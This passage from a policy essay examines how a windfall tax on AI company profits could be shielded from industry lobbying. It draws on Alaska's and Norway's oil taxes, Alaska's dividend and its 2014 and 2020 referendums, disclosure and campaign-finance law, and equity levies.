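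American courts wouldn't enforce a general rule of this kind, so it would depend on Congress's willingness to keep it. The Constitution requires federal excise taxes to be uniform across the country, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the exemption for Alaskan oil in the 1980 windfall tax.

Tax experts who disagree about much else tend to favor broad rules. Leddy found this preference at Brookings, ITEP and the Tax Foundation, although they want different reforms. ITEP, for example, would tax more of the wealth AI creates, either as that wealth grows or when heirs receive it. Their disagreement is a practical weakness, because a narrow AI tax is already much easier to write than a reform of the whole tax code.

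### Formulas and independent officials

If a formula sets the tax, companies can't bargain over it every year in the way Italian banks now do. Alaska's 2007 oil tax used such a formula. The rate was 25 percent until a company's net profit reached $30 a barrel, then rose by 0.4 percentage points for each extra dollar, up to a maximum of 50 percent. At a net profit of $90 a barrel, the rate rose to 49 percent without a new vote. But revenue also fell automatically when oil prices did, and the state relied on oil for about nine-tenths of its general budget. A formula can't stop a majority that wants to change it, and Alaska's legislature replaced this one after six years.

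A formula can also set the threshold too high. Valenti, a product manager, proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI companies agree now to share their profits above 0.25 percent of world output. He puts that threshold at $275 billion a year, which he describes as roughly triple what the most profitable companies in history have earned. Nvidia would owe nothing at its latest pace of $261 billion a year in profit.

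Norway lets specialists set the most disputed number in its oil tax. When an oil company sells to a related company, the Petroleum Price Council can set a "norm price" that the seller must use in its tax return, whatever price the two companies agreed. A similar council could publish a price for an hour of computing on each common type of AI chip. That would settle in advance whether a company's cloud division should charge its AI division $8 billion or $12 billion. The council would be less useful for setting the license fee for a leading model, because there are few market prices for comparison.

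Norway also has a tax office and an appeal board just for petroleum. Specialists are harder to fool, but they deal with the same few companies all the time and may hope to work for them one day. Formal independence also can't protect an agency's budget, as the recent cuts to the IRS show.

Alaska gives the corporation that runs its fund no say over oil taxes or over how the state spends the fund's income. Goldsmith notes that bribery cases involving legislators and oil taxes left the fund untouched.

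### Minimum rates abroad

An international minimum tax makes moving income abroad less profitable and threats to leave less credible. At 15 percent, it raises useful revenue. The Windfall Trust cites an OECD estimate of $155 billion to $190 billion a year. But it does much less to protect a steep tax, as the license-fee example showed. Even with the 25 percent minimum that the Windfall Trust suggests, a company facing a 78 percent tax would save 53 cents on each dollar of profit it moved abroad. Many governments must also consent to an agreement, and the American exemption has shown that one powerful country can weaken it for everyone.

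### Whether a dividend creates defenders

Valenti's plan would eventually pay everyone an equal dividend. He expects this to prevent capture because "everyone owns it, so everyone defends it". Alaska has paid such a dividend since 1982, so it offers a test of his prediction.

Governor Jay Hammond, who championed the dividend, wanted a "militant ring of dividend recipients" to keep politicians away from the fund, and for a long time he had one. In 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget, even though the dividends would be paid first. Goldsmith wrote in 2011 that no legislator would suggest cutting the dividend, for fear of losing the next election and every one after it.

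Then oil prices fell. The governor vetoed half of the money for the dividend in 2016, and in 2017 the legislature approved $1,100 a person when the old formula would have given more than $2,300 (Alaska Public Media, *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half*, 2017). Lawmakers now choose the amount each year. In April 2026 a House committee backed about $3,800 (KMXT, *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*, 2026), but Alaskans got $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026).

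The dividend did even less to protect the oil tax. In 2013 the state senate voted 11 to 9 to replace the sliding rate with a flat 35 percent and add new credits, and the house agreed. Opponents gathered enough signatures to force a referendum in August 2014. The oil companies' side raised $14.2 million, 29 times the $488,000 raised by those who wanted to restore the old tax. BP and ExxonMobil gave $3.6 million each, and ConocoPhillips and its Alaskan subsidiary gave $4 million between them. The new law survived by 52.7 to 47.3 percent, a margin of about 10,000 votes, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Oil Tax Cuts Veto Referendum, Ballot Measure 1 (August 2014)*.

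Voters had reasons other than advertising to keep the new law. Before credits, it taxed oil more heavily than the old law when profits were below $55 a barrel and more lightly when they were higher. A later study by Goldsmith, funded by a bank grant, found that the change explained only about 4 percent of a $2.1 billion drop in forecast oil revenue. But the new law was clearly weaker as a tax on windfalls. A Democratic legislator pointed out that, according to the same study, it would have cost the state more than $1 billion a year at the higher prices of 2012 and 2013.

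The dividend gave people little reason to defend the old tax, because the required deposits into the fund come from royalties, which the state charges as owner of the oil, separately from taxes. At the time, the dividend also depended on the fund's earnings over five years, so a lower oil tax would hardly have changed the next check.

A vote in 2020 was a better test because the dividend was by then competing with schools and roads for the same money, so a larger oil tax could plausibly have meant a larger check. A proposal to raise taxes on the three biggest fields lost by 57.9 to 42.1 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Ballot Measure 1, North Slope Oil Production Tax Increase Initiative (2020)*. Its opponents raised $20.9 million and its supporters $1.7 million. Both sides claimed to be protecting the dividend. Supporters said the tax would pay for it, while opponents said companies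 would invest less and leave the state with less revenue later. The pandemic and low oil prices made the opponents' argument more persuasive than usual. Still, voters can want a bigger check without knowing which tax rate will produce one, and the companies could afford to advertise their answer.

In July 2026, Alaska Governor Mike Dunleavy rejected a bill that would have made the oil producer Hilcorp pay the state's corporate income tax (Stone, 2026, *Dunleavy, rejecting corporate tax change, calls third Alaska LNG special session*). Hilcorp's companies had given $4.4 million to the 2020 campaign.

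Norway pays no dividend, yet by 2017 its fund held about twice as much per person as Alaska's. Marks estimates that Alaska's fund would have been worth $135 billion that year instead of $55 billion if the state had never paid dividends. Alaskans did get to use the money, and the dividend probably protected the fund from some bad investments. But it hasn't protected the tax, and there are other ways to protect a fund.

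An AI dividend might protect the tax better if the government paid it directly from the revenue, because a tax cut worth $34 billion a year would then visibly take $100 a year from each of 340 million Americans. But the checks would rise and fall with the companies' profits, so like a dividend on shares, they would give voters a financial interest in weak regulation. Valenti expects his fund to pay nothing for the first decade, when the plan would need defenders most.

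### Disclosure and limits on political money

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard and the one courts are least likely to strike down. The Supreme Court upheld a lobbying disclosure law in 1954, and in 2010 eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules for election advertising. Congress could require companies to report how much they spend lobbying on each bill, list their contacts with tax agency staff and name the members behind a trade association's campaign. These rules would expose much of the lobbying that current reports miss. Alaska's 2020 proposal would also have made oil companies' tax filings public. Public filings help outsiders check a tax but may reveal trade secrets.

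It is less clear that disclosure changes results. The oil companies' side won the 2014 vote in Alaska even though voters could look up who was paying for the campaign and a former state oil official wrote that the vote was really about political influence.

Limits on spending would go further, but the Supreme Court has ruled out most of them. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) allowed limits on donations to candidates, because donations can corrupt them, but not on independent spending. In 1978 the Court extended the right to spend to companies in ballot campaigns, so Alaska couldn't have capped the oil companies' $14.2 million. *Citizens United* (2010) extended companies' right to elections for office. An appeals court soon struck down limits on donations to groups that only spend independently, which made super PACs possible. Congress therefore can't cap what Andreessen and Horowitz give to Leading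 the Future unless the Court changes its mind or the country amends the Constitution.

Governments still have some ways to limit the industry's influence on elections. Federal contractors may not make contributions in federal elections, a ban that an appeals court upheld in 2015. The ban covers AI companies that sell directly to the Pentagon, but not their executives. Governments can also match small donations with public money, although the Supreme Court decided in 2011 that they can't give a candidate extra funds because an opponent has spent more. Matching funds help candidates who would support a windfall tax run without the industry's money, but they don't limit lobbying after the election, which the First Amendment also protects.

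### Cash, shares or early ownership

The table compares a cash tax modeled on Norway's, an equity levy like Sanders's, and a program that gives citizens shares in companies that are still small.

| | Cash tax | Equity levy | Wide early ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works before a company has profits | No, and may require refunds | Yes | Yes |
| What companies would dispute | Where they earn profit, and what counts as a cost | Which companies must pay, and how officials vote | Which companies take part, and at what price |
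| New power for officials | Little | Much | Little, once citizens have the shares |
| How a later government could undo it | Cut the rate | Sell or return the shares | Take or buy people's property |
| Strongest objection | Profit can move abroad | The state gains from weak regulation | People may sell, and managers keep control |

A cash tax is the easiest of the three to reverse, which helps lobbyists but is also useful if the tax turns out to be a mistake. Norway reduces the main objection by taxing something that can't move, but an AI tax could only partly do the same.

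Firms can't escape an equity levy by moving profits abroad, because a share of the whole company includes what its foreign subsidiaries earn. Courts might strike the levy down, since the owners could argue that it is a seizure of property or a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The fund that holds the shares could reduce the state's interest in high AI share prices by gradually selling them and investing elsewhere, much as Alaska's fund avoids investing in Alaska. Sanders's bill forbids such sales.

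A stake in an AI company is cheap if the government buys early and chooses well. A tenth of a company worth $3 billion costs $300 million. If the company grows to $500 billion, as OpenAI did, the stake is worth $50 billion before dilution from later share issues. The government can't know in advance which company will grow that much, but it could buy the same stake in 100 such companies for $30 billion and still profit if only one did. However, officials would have to choose the 100 companies, and every founder would want theirs included.

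The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so shares that belong to individuals are also better protected than Alaska's dividend, which a governor halved with a veto. Keeping ownership widely spread is harder. Russia gave nearly every citizen a privatization voucher in the early 1990s. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and a few investors ended up with control of much of the country's industry. A ban on sales for ten or twenty years would slow this concentration, but it would leave poorer families with an asset they couldn't use in an emergency.
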